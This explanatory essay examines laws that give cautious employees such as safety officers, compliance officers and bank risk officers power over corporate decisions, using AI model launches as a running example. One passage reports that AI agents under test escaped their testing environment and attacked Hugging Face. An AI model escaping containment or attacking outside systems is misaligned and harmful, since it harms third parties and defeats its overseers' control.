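# Regulating companies by empowering their own cautious employees

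## What does it mean to regulate a company through its own cautious employees?

Governments usually regulate a company through direct mandates, which are rules that tell the company itself what it must do, must not do or must achieve. For example, they limit how much sulphur a factory may emit and require a drug maker to run certain trials before it sells a pill. Lawmakers can also pass insider-empowering rules, which give particular people inside the company, such as risk managers, security officers or safety engineers, a legal right to object, to withhold a signature, to halt an activity or to report to the authorities without losing their jobs. Bank risk officers hold powers of this kind, and some AI statutes now protect safety staff who report dangers.

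Suppose an AI company has finished training a new model. The product team wants to launch it on Monday, but the safety team wants four more weeks because it has seen something odd in its tests that it cannot yet explain. If no law applies, the chief executive hears both teams and decides, and the safety team can only try to persuade the chief executive to wait.

A direct mandate narrows what the chief executive may decide. If the law forbids release until the developer has completed a list of tests, and the safety team needs four weeks to run tests on that list, the launch has to wait, regardless of what anyone at the company thinks. But if the team finds an odd result that concerns something legislators didn't anticipate, the mandate doesn't help, and the product team can correctly point out that the model has passed everything the law requires.

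A rule that empowers insiders strengthens cautious employees in the argument over when to release a model, without setting the date itself. The head of safety might gain the right to make a case to the board, protection from being fired for doing so, or the power to delay the launch. Such a rule can address problems that regulators did not foresee, because the safety team can object to something that is on no official list. But it works only if someone objects. If the safety team is timid or has noticed nothing, the model ships on schedule, whereas a mandate would have delayed it even if every employee wanted to launch.

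Some rules lie between these two. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a company's work at which it applies. Technology-based rules apply when the company acts, and prescribe equipment or steps to follow. Performance-based rules apply to the output, and set a result the company must reach or avoid. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage. The company must study its own hazards and write a plan to control them, but it chooses what goes into the plan. Under the US Department of Agriculture's 1996 rules, for example, meat and poultry plants must find the points in production where they can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it and keep records. The plant picks the limits and needs no approval in advance. Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach suits industries in which firms differ a good deal and regulators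 have trouble measuring outputs.

That description fits AI development fairly well. A management-based rule would require the company in the example to have a written testing plan, but it would not determine whose view prevails when the product team proposes to cut the testing short.

The argument for giving power to individual employees starts from what insiders can find out. The clearest case in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) is the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. Headquarters sent a team, normally of three, twice a year without notice, and each visit lasted more than a week. At another firm, a quality manager slipped under-strength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them. Government inspectors had no legal authority to run such a test.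 These anecdotes come from interviews with executives who had some reason to praise their own inspectors. Braithwaite concluded that companies may be more capable than government of policing themselves, but are not necessarily more willing.

### Five kinds of power

Law can strengthen the hand of a willing insider in five ways, and one statute may use several of them.

1. Access to information and to the board. German pollution-control law requires the operator of a plant to ask its environmental officer's opinion before relevant investments, and to let the officer take an important unresolved dispute with the plant manager to the top decision-maker, as Renken (1994), in *Der Betriebsbeauftragte für Umweltschutz* ("The company officer for environmental protection"), explains.
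2. Protection from retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion or other harm done to an employee for raising a concern. Since 1990 the same German law has barred operators from dismissing the officer except on grounds that would justify dismissal without notice, and the protection lasts for a year after the officer leaves the post.
3. A required signature. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States certify their financial reports personally, with legal consequences for a false certification.
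4. Stop authority, the formal power to block or halt a release, a batch, a loan or an operation. A hospital that uses radioactive material in the United States must give its radiation safety officer enough authority to "stop unsafe operations", in the words of the federal regulation that FindLaw's *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program* reproduces.
5. Guaranteed independence and resources. The same regulation obliges the hospital to provide that officer with sufficient "organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative".

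These powers would have different effects on the dispute over the launch. Access would ensure that the request for four weeks was heard, and protection would make it safer to ask, but neither would delay the launch once the chief executive had decided to go ahead. A required signature could delay it, provided that the person who must sign is the one with doubts. Someone with stop authority could hold the launch outright. Independence and resources matter earlier, since they affect whether the safety team had the people and computing time to find the odd result.

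Many laws give insiders duties as well as rights, sometimes in the same provision. Section 54 of Germany's *Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz*, published by the federal environment agency (UBA), makes the officer "berechtigt und verpflichtet" (entitled and obliged) to press for cleaner processes and products. A duty to object lets an employee tell the chief executive that there is no choice, whereas an employee with only a right must choose to use it, against colleagues and perhaps at the risk of a bonus.

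Braithwaite based a proposal on this. A company's compliance director would have to report to the regulator whenever management overruled the compliance group, and would be criminally liable for failing to do so. This duty is formally a burden on the director, but it would give the director leverage, because managers would know that every override brings them closer to an investigation. (An override is a decision by senior management or the board to go ahead despite an insider's objection.) However, the director would be personally at risk, and fear of prosecution for staying silent would be a reason to report trivial matters.

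Rights can be weaker than they look. German operators have a duty to support their environmental officer, but they owe it to the state, not to the officer. Renken explains that the officer therefore cannot go to court to make the authorities enforce it, and that legal commentators would allow a suit against the operator only if the officer's contract contained the same terms. In 1987 the jurist Udo Steiner noticed that the literature recorded almost no court decisions about these officers, and supposed that none had been needed. Parliament added protection against dismissal three years later, and Renken inferred from this that earlier conflicts had probably ended at the environment's expense. The lack of lawsuits is consistent with both explanations, so it is poor evidence that a right is working.

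### From the German environmental officer to the compliance department

The German officers are one of the older deliberate attempts to regulate in this way. In 1972 the legal scholar Eckard Rehbinder and two co-authors proposed an environmental officer for industrial companies, arguing that the state could do only so much from outside. By Renken's account, their officer would have ranked directly below top management and had a say in investments and in where new plants were built. After a serious breakdown that endangered health or the environment, the officer would have had to report to the authorities even against management's will. The 1974 statute kept the post but dropped most of these powers, making the officer an adviser with tasks only inside the company. Parliament extended the model to water in 1976 and to waste in 1977, and by the mid-1990s Germany had an estimated 3,500 such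 officers.

*Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (Teubner, 1983) offered a theory to fit the practice. It distinguished three kinds of law, using contracts as an example. Formal law requires only that the parties really agreed, whatever the result. Substantive law changes the terms. Reflexive law, as Teubner called it, tries to even out the parties' bargaining power and then leaves them to make their own deal. Applied to companies, the state stops trying to dictate results and instead sets rules of procedure, organisation and competence, so that the company has to deal with outside conflicts within its own decision-making. Teubner hoped that an "organizational conscience" might work if the law forced companies to do this.

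Teubner presented this as a hypothesis that rests on debatable assumptions and still needs strong empirical testing. Blankenburg objected in *The Poverty of Evolutionism* that Teubner applied theories made for one level of explanation to another, which usually leaves an argument "purely associative".

Rehbinder (1988), in *Reflexives Recht und Praxis* ("Reflexive law and practice"), came closer to testing the idea, using as his example the environmental officers he had proposed sixteen years earlier. According to Renken's summary, he found that the law had certainly succeeded in making companies organise their own environmental protection, but had not changed how they behaved towards the environment. Many officers had come to represent the company to the authorities, a role the statute did not mention, and in practice this seemed to consist mainly of negotiating official demands down. Rehbinder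 blamed their low rank and their lack of any power to make decisions. He also thought that environmental protection, unlike capital and labour, had no group within the firm whose power rested on it.

Symbolic compliance means setting up offices and procedures that look like obedience to a law while decisions stay as they were. The German officers seem to be an early case, but the evidence is limited. The studies of practice that Renken names are a survey of officers from the early 1980s and an inquiry by the oil company Deutsche BP in 1986, and asking officers about their work cannot show how the same plants would have behaved without them. Officers had the most influence where a direct mandate backed them. Their most important task in practice was monitoring whether the plant kept to the law and its permit, which Renken explains by noting that a breach of permit conditions could lead the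 authorities to shut the plant.

During the reform of 1990, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, asked that officers be given the power to take measures themselves to prevent or end serious breaches of the law. The federal government refused. Industry had argued that an officer who acted for the authorities inside the plant would lose management's trust, and with it the information needed to do the job. Steiner generalized this argument, claiming that any new power makes an officer less effective if it endangers that trust. The drafters of a proposed environmental code, Rehbinder among them, conceded that trust might suffer but replied that experience with radiation protection officers, who already had such powers, was evidence against this. The reform gave officers protection from dismissal and a say on new processes and products, but no power to decide.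 Later law has extended the protections. Waste officers, for example, had no special protection from dismissal when Renken wrote but now have it, according to Bayerisches Landesamt für Umwelt's *Betriebsbeauftragte* (2022), an overview by Bavaria's environment agency.

In the United States, a similar structure developed with much less legislation. In *Corporate Governance in an Era of Compliance*, Griffith (2016) described the modern compliance department as a structure that government imposes inside firms to detect and deter breaches of law and policy. Its head commonly reports to the chief executive and often also to the board, and large firms have hired hundreds or even thousands of compliance officers. According to Griffith, government pressed firms to create these departments through prosecutions and regulatory enforcement, and above all through the settlements that ended them. He objected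 that nobody had subjected these arrangements to public comment or cost-benefit analysis, and doubted that enforcers had the information or the incentives to design a company's internal structure.

Griffith (2020) later sharpened the complaint in *Agency, Authority, and Compliance*. He argued that compliance officers tend to adopt regulators' wishes, even where these go beyond the law, because they owe their authority to regulators. He thought they should answer to the company's lawyers instead. Rehbinder had worried about the reverse, that officers would become the company's advocates against the state. Both can be right about different jobs. An insider is probably loyal to whoever controls the post, the budget and the next promotion, which is why the details of a rule matter so much.

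### What "works better" could mean

A rule that empowers insiders can be judged by whether it does better than a direct mandate aimed at the same danger, or by whether it adds anything where a direct mandate already exists, as in the German plants with their permits. These comparisons are easy to confuse, but a rule could fail as a replacement for a mandate and still be worth having as a supplement.

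"Better" also has at least four meanings. The most obvious is fewer harms. Coglianese and Lazer call this effectiveness, meaning a rule's effect on the social goal it serves. The number of objections raised or launches delayed is no substitute for measuring that effect. If the safety team gets its four weeks and finds nothing, the delay may still have been sensible as insurance, but it prevented no harm, and counting it as a success would overstate the rule's effectiveness.

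This kind of regulation can also be judged by whether it costs less, which depends on whose costs are counted. Braithwaite argued that the state could never afford enough inspectors of its own. He gave the example of American securities dealers. Their self-regulating association inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968, while the federal regulator inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association in 1969. But the industry still has to pay for inspections by an association or a compliance department. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that any kind of rule can achieve its goal and still cost more than the goal is worth.

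Insiders are naturally best placed to give early warning, since the safety team sees an odd result weeks or months before anyone outside could. But the extra time doesn't help a regulator prevent harm if it lacks the power or the will to act.

The last meaning is that such rules may be easier to enact. A legislature that doesn't know or can't agree on how safe a product must be may still agree that the people who check it should be free to speak. But if companies resist a rule in proportion to how much it would constrain them, the versions that pass most easily will often have the least effect. The German history suggests this, since parliament accepted the environmental officer without the duty to report to the authorities, and the government again rejected the power to intervene sixteen years later.

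## How can one employee's legal right change what a company does?

A head of safety who objects to a launch is one person opposing a product team and often a chief executive, with forecast sales at stake. An employee with a legal right is still outnumbered, but the right can influence the decision by changing what management expects to happen if it goes ahead anyway.

In the example of the company that wants to launch a model on Monday, the first step is that the safety team learns of the odd result before the board, the regulator or the public, because it ran the tests. A company's own staff usually learn of a problem first, but not always. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI,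 the company claims it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack, days later.

An employee's objection needs a legal basis. Without one, it is only an opinion to be weighed against the product team's. But if a statute requires the head of safety to sign a statement that testing is complete, a refusal to sign creates a legal problem for the company. Its lawyers, insurers and outside directors, who had no view about the test result, now have their own reasons to ask about it.

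If the chief executive overrides the objection, there is a record that a qualified person gave a specific warning on a specific date and that a named executive went ahead. That record can help a plaintiff seeking punitive damages (money meant to punish, on top of compensation). Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a company pays punitive damages for an employee's acts only if an officer, director or managing agent was at fault, for instance by authorising or ratifying them. The plaintiff must also prove oppression, fraud or malice. Malice includes despicable conduct with "willful and conscious disregard for the safety of others", according to the definition quoted in a Santa Barbara Superior Court ruling. A written objection that the chief executive received is good evidence that the disregard was conscious.

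Plaintiffs can lose punitive damages if they have no evidence that a managing agent knew of the misconduct. Horvitz & Levy, an appellate law firm, describes a California case in which a managing agent made the final decision to dismiss an employee. The Court of Appeal found no evidence that he knew of any malicious conduct by the subordinates who had recommended the dismissal, so it did not let the punitive damages stand. Decisions like this give executives a reason not to ask how their subordinates behaved. They also support letting safety officers go directly to the board, since directors who have heard a warning can't later claim they didn't know.

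California's case against OpenAI relies on other statutes, but what the company knew is also central to it. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" and that, in the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped the testing environment. A dated internal warning would help a court determine whether OpenAI ignored those signs or missed them.

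### The price of going ahead

The record affects the decision only if it makes going ahead expensive enough. Let D be the cost of delay, after subtracting the ordinary losses that the company expects to avoid by waiting. Let F be the added penalty, meaning what the company would pay because it overrode an objection, beyond what it would have paid if nobody had objected. Let q be the probability that the company has to pay it. Management that cares only about money waits when

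q × F > D.

Suppose that four weeks of delay would cost $30 million. If managers think there is a 5 percent chance of paying a penalty for going ahead, the penalty has to exceed $600 million before they will wait. If they think the chance is 50 percent, it only has to exceed $60 million.

The meaning of q depends on the law. In an ordinary damages case, the danger has to hurt someone. A regulator might be able to fine a company for an improper override that has hurt nobody, in which case q is the chance that the override comes to light. Braithwaite's proposal that compliance directors must report every override would raise that chance to nearly 100 percent, so a penalty slightly above $30 million would be enough.

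The right can fail in several ways. D may be enormous if a rival is about to launch a similar product. The company may pay the penalty years later, while the executive who made the decision collects a bonus this year. And q depends on someone being willing to put the objection in writing, when employees who report misconduct often suffer retaliation.

The same arithmetic applies to stop authority. Management can't lawfully go ahead without the officer's consent, but it can often replace the officer with someone more agreeable, or reorganise the work so that the launch no longer needs that consent. Protecting the officer from dismissal makes the veto harder to get around.

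The inequality can hold even if the officer is wrong, so a mistaken objection can also delay a launch. An insider's power is therefore worth having only if the insider's judgement adds something to management's.

### One approval or two

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) presents a simple model of this problem, in which two fallible evaluators review each project. It compares hierarchies, in which both must accept a project, with systems in which either can accept it alone. If each evaluator accepts a given project with probability p, independently of the other, a hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the other system with probability 2p − p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is never negative, so requiring both approvals lets through fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. The organisation should require both approvals if the projects that get mixed reviews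 would lose money on average.

The same reasoning applies to adding a safety officer. Suppose a company considers 100 releases, of which 20 are dangerous. Managers approve 95 percent of the safe ones and 50 percent of the dangerous ones, so on their own they release 76 safe products and 10 dangerous ones. The law then requires a safety officer's approval too. The officer, judging independently, approves 85 percent of safe releases and 20 percent of dangerous ones. On average, 64.6 safe products and 2 dangerous ones now reach the public.

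The officer has prevented 8 dangerous releases and blocked 11.4 safe ones. The second approval is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than 11.4 ÷ 8, or about 1.4, times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Products that can do serious harm should easily meet this condition. If a dangerous release does ten times as much harm, the net benefit is 8 × 10 − 11.4 = 68.6, counting the harm from each blocked safe release as 1.

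A company might still refuse to appoint such an officer, because it doesn't bear all the harm. If outsiders bear nine-tenths of it, the company loses only as much from a dangerous release as from a blocked safe one. That ratio of 1 is below the break-even ratio of 1.4, so the company does better without the officer, while society loses the gain of 68.6. This is a reason for the law to require the second approval.

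Officers usually work for the people they are checking, and some will give way. If the officer yields to pressure half the time, 6 dangerous releases and 70.3 safe ones go out. The benefit halves, but the break-even ratio stays the same because the pressure removes correct and mistaken objections in equal proportion. In practice, an officer may give way on weak cases and hold firm on strong ones, which would keep most of the benefit and block fewer safe releases. But if managers push hardest for their most ambitious products, and those are also the most dangerous, the pressure will mostly remove objections to dangerous releases.

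These figures depend on the assumption that the officer's mistakes are independent of the managers'. Sah and Stiglitz state the same assumption in a footnote, but it will rarely hold inside a company. The officer and the managers read the same test reports, attend the same meetings and want the company to succeed. The dangerous releases that managers approve are presumably the ones that look safe, so the officer will tend to miss the danger too.

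Suppose the officer is as accurate as before, missing 4 of the 20 dangerous releases, but managers miss the same 4. Then 4 dangerous releases go out instead of 2. If the officer and managers also agree as far as possible about the safe releases, 68 of those go out. If managers instead catch all 4 of the dangerous releases that the officer misses, no dangerous release goes out. An officer with separate tests and different training can therefore be more useful than one who is slightly more accurate but misses the same dangers as management.

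| Who must approve | Dangerous releases | Safe releases | Net gain over managers alone, if a dangerous release costs ten times a blocked safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers alone | 10 | 76 | 0 |
| Managers and an independent officer | 2 | 64.6 | 68.6 |
| Managers and an officer who yields half the time | 6 | 70.3 | 34.3 |
| Managers and an officer with the same blind spots | 4 | 68 | 52 |

An officer who has no separate information and adopts the managers' verdict half the time produces the same figures as one who yields half the time, so outsiders who saw only the results couldn't tell which problem the company had. Real figures are harder to find, though Tobias Berg's study of bank loans measured what happens when risk managers get involved.

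The two judgements can also depend on each other because each evaluator knows about the other. When Sah and Stiglitz let evaluators choose how strict to be, those in a hierarchy set a lower standard than those whose approval was enough on its own. A lower standard is not necessarily a fault. In one of their examples, when good projects are scarce enough, the best hierarchy has one office that passes every good project along with many bad ones, and another that is strict enough to block every bad one.

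Symbolic compliance, where a company has a safety officer who doesn't hold firm, can be worse than having no safety officer, because managers may relax if they expect someone else to check their work. Suppose they approve 14 of 20 dangerous releases, instead of the 10 they would have approved if they alone had been responsible. A firm officer reduces the 14 to 2.8. An officer who yields half the time lets 8.4 through, which is not much better than having no officer, and one who always yields lets through all 14.

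The model is also relevant to the choice between a required signature and a veto. Sah and Stiglitz showed that requiring both evaluators to accept a project has the same result as letting either of them veto it, as long as communication costs nothing. But a person with a veto has to tell the others to stop. If the safety officer does nothing because they are ill, overworked or frightened, the launch is held up if it needs their signature but goes ahead if they only have a veto.

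### Disagreeing, leaving and speaking up

In the two-approval model, an officer makes a difference only by refusing approval. Disagreement inside an organisation can also affect what its leaders choose in the first place. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models an organisation of two people. A decision maker, who knows the facts, selects a project, and an implementer, who may not know them, carries it out. Both have personal preferences among the projects, and success depends on which project is chosen and how well it is carried out.

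If the decision maker and the implementer favour the same project, the decision maker can pick it against the evidence and still count on enthusiastic work. If the implementer prefers another project, a poor choice will probably get half-hearted work, so the decision maker has more reason to follow the evidence. The implementer also has more reason to trust the decision, because they can infer that a boss who expected resistance had good grounds for it. But people put less effort into projects they dislike. By this reasoning, an organisation gains from subordinates who may disagree when the best choice depends heavily on the facts and leaders are tempted to ignore them. It loses when several projects would do equally well and success depends mainly on enthusiasm.

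Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005), in an earlier draft under the same title, called this "passive resistance". It requires no legal rights, and an AI company whose engineers are hard to replace may already have some of it. But the resistance in the model protects the organisation's success, not the public. Engineers who own shares in the company may work hard on a profitable launch that endangers other people. A law can give someone whose job is to consider those people the power to object. Since that person doesn't have to carry out the launch, the company gets a dissenter without staffing the project with people who dislike it.

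Dissenters also have to stay at the company. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) distinguishes exit, leaving an organisation that has become unsatisfactory, from voice, speaking up to try to put it right. Exit is often more comfortable. Writing about American habits, Hirschman asked why people would contradict others and get into trouble if they could always leave instead. But he also described cases, including Nigeria's railways and public schools, in which exit did not lead to improvement and voice was "fatally weakened" because the people who cared most about quality had left.

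A company can lose its cautious employees without dismissing any of them, because they may resign. If the safety officer who stands firm in the example resigns and a more compliant one takes over, the number of dangerous releases rises from 2 back towards 10. Employees with other job offers can leave most easily, and their objections may well have carried the most weight. A legal right to object gives cautious employees more reason to stay, because it makes speaking up safer and more likely to succeed.

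Easy exit has some advantages for the dissenter, though. An employee with another job waiting has less to fear from retaliation, and a threat to resign may sway a chief executive who has ignored the argument. Exit and voice can also overlap. Hirschman thought that the hippies, who dropped out of society conspicuously, came closer to voice than the pilgrims and pioneers, who simply left. A safety officer who resigns publicly and explains why also uses both, but can do so only once, and the company then chooses the successor.

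### Can a veto make a company too cautious?

Safety officers take the blame for a dangerous release and get little credit for a safe one, so they may be tempted to refuse anything doubtful. Suppose the officer in the example becomes stricter and approves only 50 percent of safe releases and 5 percent of dangerous ones. The company then releases 38 safe products and 0.5 dangerous ones. This is still better for the company than having no officer if a dangerous release costs it more than four times as much as a blocked safe one. But compared with the original officer, the stricter one blocks another 26.6 safe releases to prevent 1.5 more dangerous ones, which is better for the company only if a dangerous release costs more than about 18 times as much as a blocked safe one. An officer can therefore be much too cautious and still be better than none, so evidence of fewer accidents can't show that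 an officer with a veto has struck the right balance. The public may lose too, if the blocked products would have been useful.

The officer could also use the veto to bargain. If a four-week delay costs the company $30 million, the officer could withhold approval to get a larger department, a promotion or a say in an unrelated dispute. Nobody would have to mention the trade, because the officer could keep asking for further tests.

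The law can limit both problems with a recorded override, which lets management go ahead as long as it writes down the officer's objection and its own reasons for rejecting it. Management will then give up no more than q × F to get the officer's approval, and q is small if the objection is baseless and the penalty depends on actual harm. Officers also have to consider their reputations, since anyone can look up how their earlier warnings turned out. The record can also help management, because an executive who investigated a warning and had good grounds for rejecting it can deny conscious disregard far more convincingly than one who ignored it.

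The effect depends on what triggers the penalty. If the law penalises every override, q is close to one even when the objection has no merit, and the officer regains the power to bargain. The same problem arises, in a milder form, if every override sets off an investigation, as it might under Braithwaite's proposal. If the law penalises only harm of the kind that the officer warned about, managers can safely override a frivolous objection. But then officers who want to protect themselves have a reason to warn about everything, so that they have a warning on file whatever goes wrong, and managers learn less from each warning.

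Overrides are least suitable for the largest dangers, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets is considering a launch that has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would cost outsiders $1 trillion. The expected harm to outsiders is $10 billion, but the expected penalty can't exceed $500 million, which is 1 percent of the company's assets. If waiting would cost the company $600 million, and its managers consider only the money, they will record the objection and go ahead. For dangers on that scale, there is a stronger case for a direct mandate or for a veto that management can't override, even if the veto makes the company too cautious about other releases.

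## Do chief risk officers make banks safer?

Banks are a good place to test such rules because, after the 2008 financial crisis, American law required some of them, but not slightly smaller ones, to strengthen their risk oversight. The chief risk officer (CRO) is the executive responsible for measuring and limiting the risks a bank takes. A CRO's staff estimate how much the bank could lose if borrowers default or interest rates rise, check that lenders and traders stay within the limits the board has approved, and report those who don't.

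Chief risk officers (CROs) don't all see their job as saying no. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of CROs in banking, describes some risk departments that wanted to use their expertise to influence major business decisions. Others wanted the bank to include risk measures when it judges performance.

### What American law requires

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, required the Federal Reserve to make large banks set up a risk committee, a group of directors who oversee how the bank manages risk. *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (Wishnick 2026) describes a rival bill that would have required such committees at listed companies in every industry, to protect their shareholders. Congress preferred a version aimed at the stability of the financial system.

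The Fed issued its rules in 2014. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a CRO. Congress raised the threshold for committees to $50 billion in 2018 and the Fed revised its rules the following year, so both requirements now start at $50 billion. (Formally, they apply to the holding companies that own the banks.)

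eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (2014) sets out the rule for companies with at least $100 billion, as it stood in July 2026. The CRO must have experience of managing risk at large, complex financial firms, must oversee the bank's risk limits, and must report weaknesses and emerging risks to the risk committee. The CRO answers directly to both that committee and the chief executive, and the CRO's pay has to be consistent with giving an objective assessment of risk. The committee must meet at least once a quarter, under a chair who hasn't worked for the bank in the previous three years. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) has almost identical provisions for companies with $50 billion to $100 billion.

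These rules give the CRO access to the board and some independence, but no authority to stop risky activities. The CRO is responsible for "resolving risk-management deficiencies in a timely manner", but the rule doesn't give the CRO power to order a trading desk to close a position. At banks with at least $100 billion in assets, the rule requires "senior management", not specifically the CRO, to approve each new product or business line in advance. It also doesn't protect the CRO from dismissal.

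A second regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises banks with a national charter. ABA Banking Journal's *OCC proposes to raise heightened standards threshold for banks* (2025) describes guidelines the OCC adopted in 2014, which call for a written framework for governing risk at national banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The guidelines also make it harder for a chief executive to remove a troublesome risk officer, because the board or its risk committee has to approve.

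In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold for these guidelines to $700 billion. That would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). The OCC could still apply the guidelines to smaller banks that are highly complex or unusually risky. It also asked whether to exempt banks that are well capitalised and well managed, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes. The proposal concerns only the OCC's guidelines, so the Fed's requirement to have a CRO would remain.

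### Powerful risk officers and risky derivatives

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010), which uses an index of how strong a bank's risk management is. A bank scores higher if it has a designated chief risk officer (CRO), if the CRO is among its five best-paid executives, and if the CRO's pay is close to the chief executive's. It also scores higher if the directors who oversee risk have worked in banking and if their committee meets often. The index is the first principal component of these measures, the weighted combination that captures the most variation between banks.

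Ellul and Yerramilli collected this information by hand for the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in the United States, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets. Banks with a high score in 2006 had less exposure to mortgage-backed securities without government backing during the crisis, and a smaller share of their loans went bad. In the main test, which covered 2000 to 2008, when a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the following year was 0.62 standard deviations lower. Tail risk here means the average loss on the bank's shares on the 5 percent of days when the stock market did worst.

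This result comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, so permanent differences between banks can't explain it, but a change in a bank's attitude to risk could. A board that has become more cautious might promote its CRO and reduce the bank's risks in the same year, even if the CRO had no influence on the reduction. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used data from at least three years earlier to isolate the effect of the index. The result held, but the method depends on those older data being related to current risk only through the index, which is hard to verify.

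A risk expert with high rank may also want the bank to take more risk. Regulators tried to curb risk-taking at the start of the century, and many banks responded by appointing chief risk officers (CROs). *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) studied the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks with a CRO were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated options and swaps, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a borrower's ability to pay.) They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

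Pernell and her co-authors offered two explanations. The first is that risk managers had their own agenda. They had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, and they won it back by promising higher profits for a given amount of risk. In a release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell said they came to see a bank's margin for error as something that didn't serve shareholders, and derivatives as a way to raise risk to the limit of what was allowed. The second explanation is that the heads of trading desks policed themselves less once a senior executive was in charge of risk, like the managers in the two-approval model who relax because somebody else will check.

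A bank could deal with the first problem by hiring and paying CROs to prevent losses. That might not solve the second, because even a cautious CRO could leave the bank worse off if traders become less careful in response and the CRO can't fully make up for it.

The evidence that CROs caused the increase in derivatives is fairly weak. A bank that was already planning to trade more derivatives had good reason to hire someone to manage them, so the plan may have led to the appointment. Banks also use derivatives to protect themselves, so larger holdings don't always bring larger losses. Many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis without getting into nearly as much trouble, which Pernell called a puzzle.

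### What happened when banks had no choice

Dodd-Frank allowed a better test, because some banks added a risk committee or a CRO only when the law made them. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used data on 94 listed banks from 2005 to 2015. Among banks the law covered, they compared the change in risk at those that began complying after it passed with the change at those that already complied. Dodd-Frank also brought in stress tests and limits on trading, but the comparison cancels out their effects if they affected both groups equally.

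The second test compared banks on either side of each threshold. It used banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets for risk committees, and banks with $20 billion to $80 billion for CROs. Banks just below a threshold should resemble those just above it in most ways except what the law required of them.

Neither test showed that a risk committee or a CRO reduced risk, measured by either daily swings in the share price or tail risk. The first test gave weak evidence that compulsory CROs increased it. Risk fell strongly after the law passed, but it fell no more at the banks that had to create the new posts than at the others. Banks did write more about risk, with the word appearing in their annual reports an average of 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

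This is the most direct evidence on whether the mandate worked, but the study could have missed a modest benefit because only a fraction of the 94 banks had to change anything. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also counted anyone with "risk" in their title as a CRO, because they couldn't check from public filings whether the officer had the required expertise or reporting lines. The threshold test also provides little evidence about the very largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage.

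In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) followed listed banks from 2003 to 2018 and separated those that chose to have a risk committee from those that had to. In 2006, 24 of the 61 banks with more than $10 billion in assets had one. These 24 banks were no less risky than the others during the crisis, and they earned a lower return on assets. Over the full period, banks that set up a committee in 2010 or later, when they knew the law required it, showed no significant change in risk or performance.

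Banks that set up a risk committee before 2010 had lower tail risk afterwards, but their daily share prices became more volatile and their returns fell. The results were better where committee members had experience or training in managing financial risk. Having such people as half the members, rather than none, was associated with a reduction in bad loans equal to 0.25 percent of assets, half the 2006 average of 0.5 percent for banks with committees. Banks with these qualified members also earned more for their shareholders relative to the risk they took.

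Before 2010, banks chose when to set up a committee, so the comparison isn't an experiment. The measure of expertise is rough because it counts anyone with an MBA as an expert. Among compulsory committees, more expertise by this measure was associated with larger loan losses and higher profits, so expertise doesn't always lead to caution.

Stulz and his co-authors also interviewed 19 people who chaired risk committees, 14 of them at banks. The chairs described regular contact with the CRO, often without the chief executive present, and none wanted to hand the work back to the audit committee. But their ratings of how often the committee disagreed with management about risk policy averaged 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (the maximum). That could mean that managers bring only sensible proposals to a committee they respect, or that the committee seldom challenges them. The chairs had reason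 to prefer the first interpretation because they were describing their own work. On average, they estimated that regulatory matters took up 54 percent of meeting time, which left less for risks that no regulator had asked about.

### When a risk manager must approve each loan

A CRO oversees risk across a whole bank, while other risk managers decide on individual transactions. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg 2015) measured the effect of these other managers using about 76,000 mortgage applications to a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank paid its loan officers according to how much they lent, but gave its risk managers a fixed salary and blamed them if too many loans went bad. No law required this arrangement.

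The bank's computer gave each applicant a rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and compared the size of the loan with the value of the home. Loan officers could approve the safer applications on their own. The riskier ones went to a risk manager in another office, who read the documents, never spoke to the borrower, and made the final decision within a day or two. In one case the risk manager refused a loan for an old house because it plainly needed repairs that nobody had budgeted for and the applicants couldn't afford.

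In May 2009 the bank extended the requirement for a risk manager's approval to loans that officers could previously approve alone. For the loans affected, the odds of default within two years fell by almost 60 percent relative to other loans. Berg found the same pattern at the cutoff between ratings. Among loans worth 90 to 100 percent of the home's value, those with a rating of 5 didn't need a risk manager's approval, and 4.36 percent of them defaulted. Loans with a rating of 6 were rated as riskier but needed that approval, and only 2.54 percent of them defaulted.

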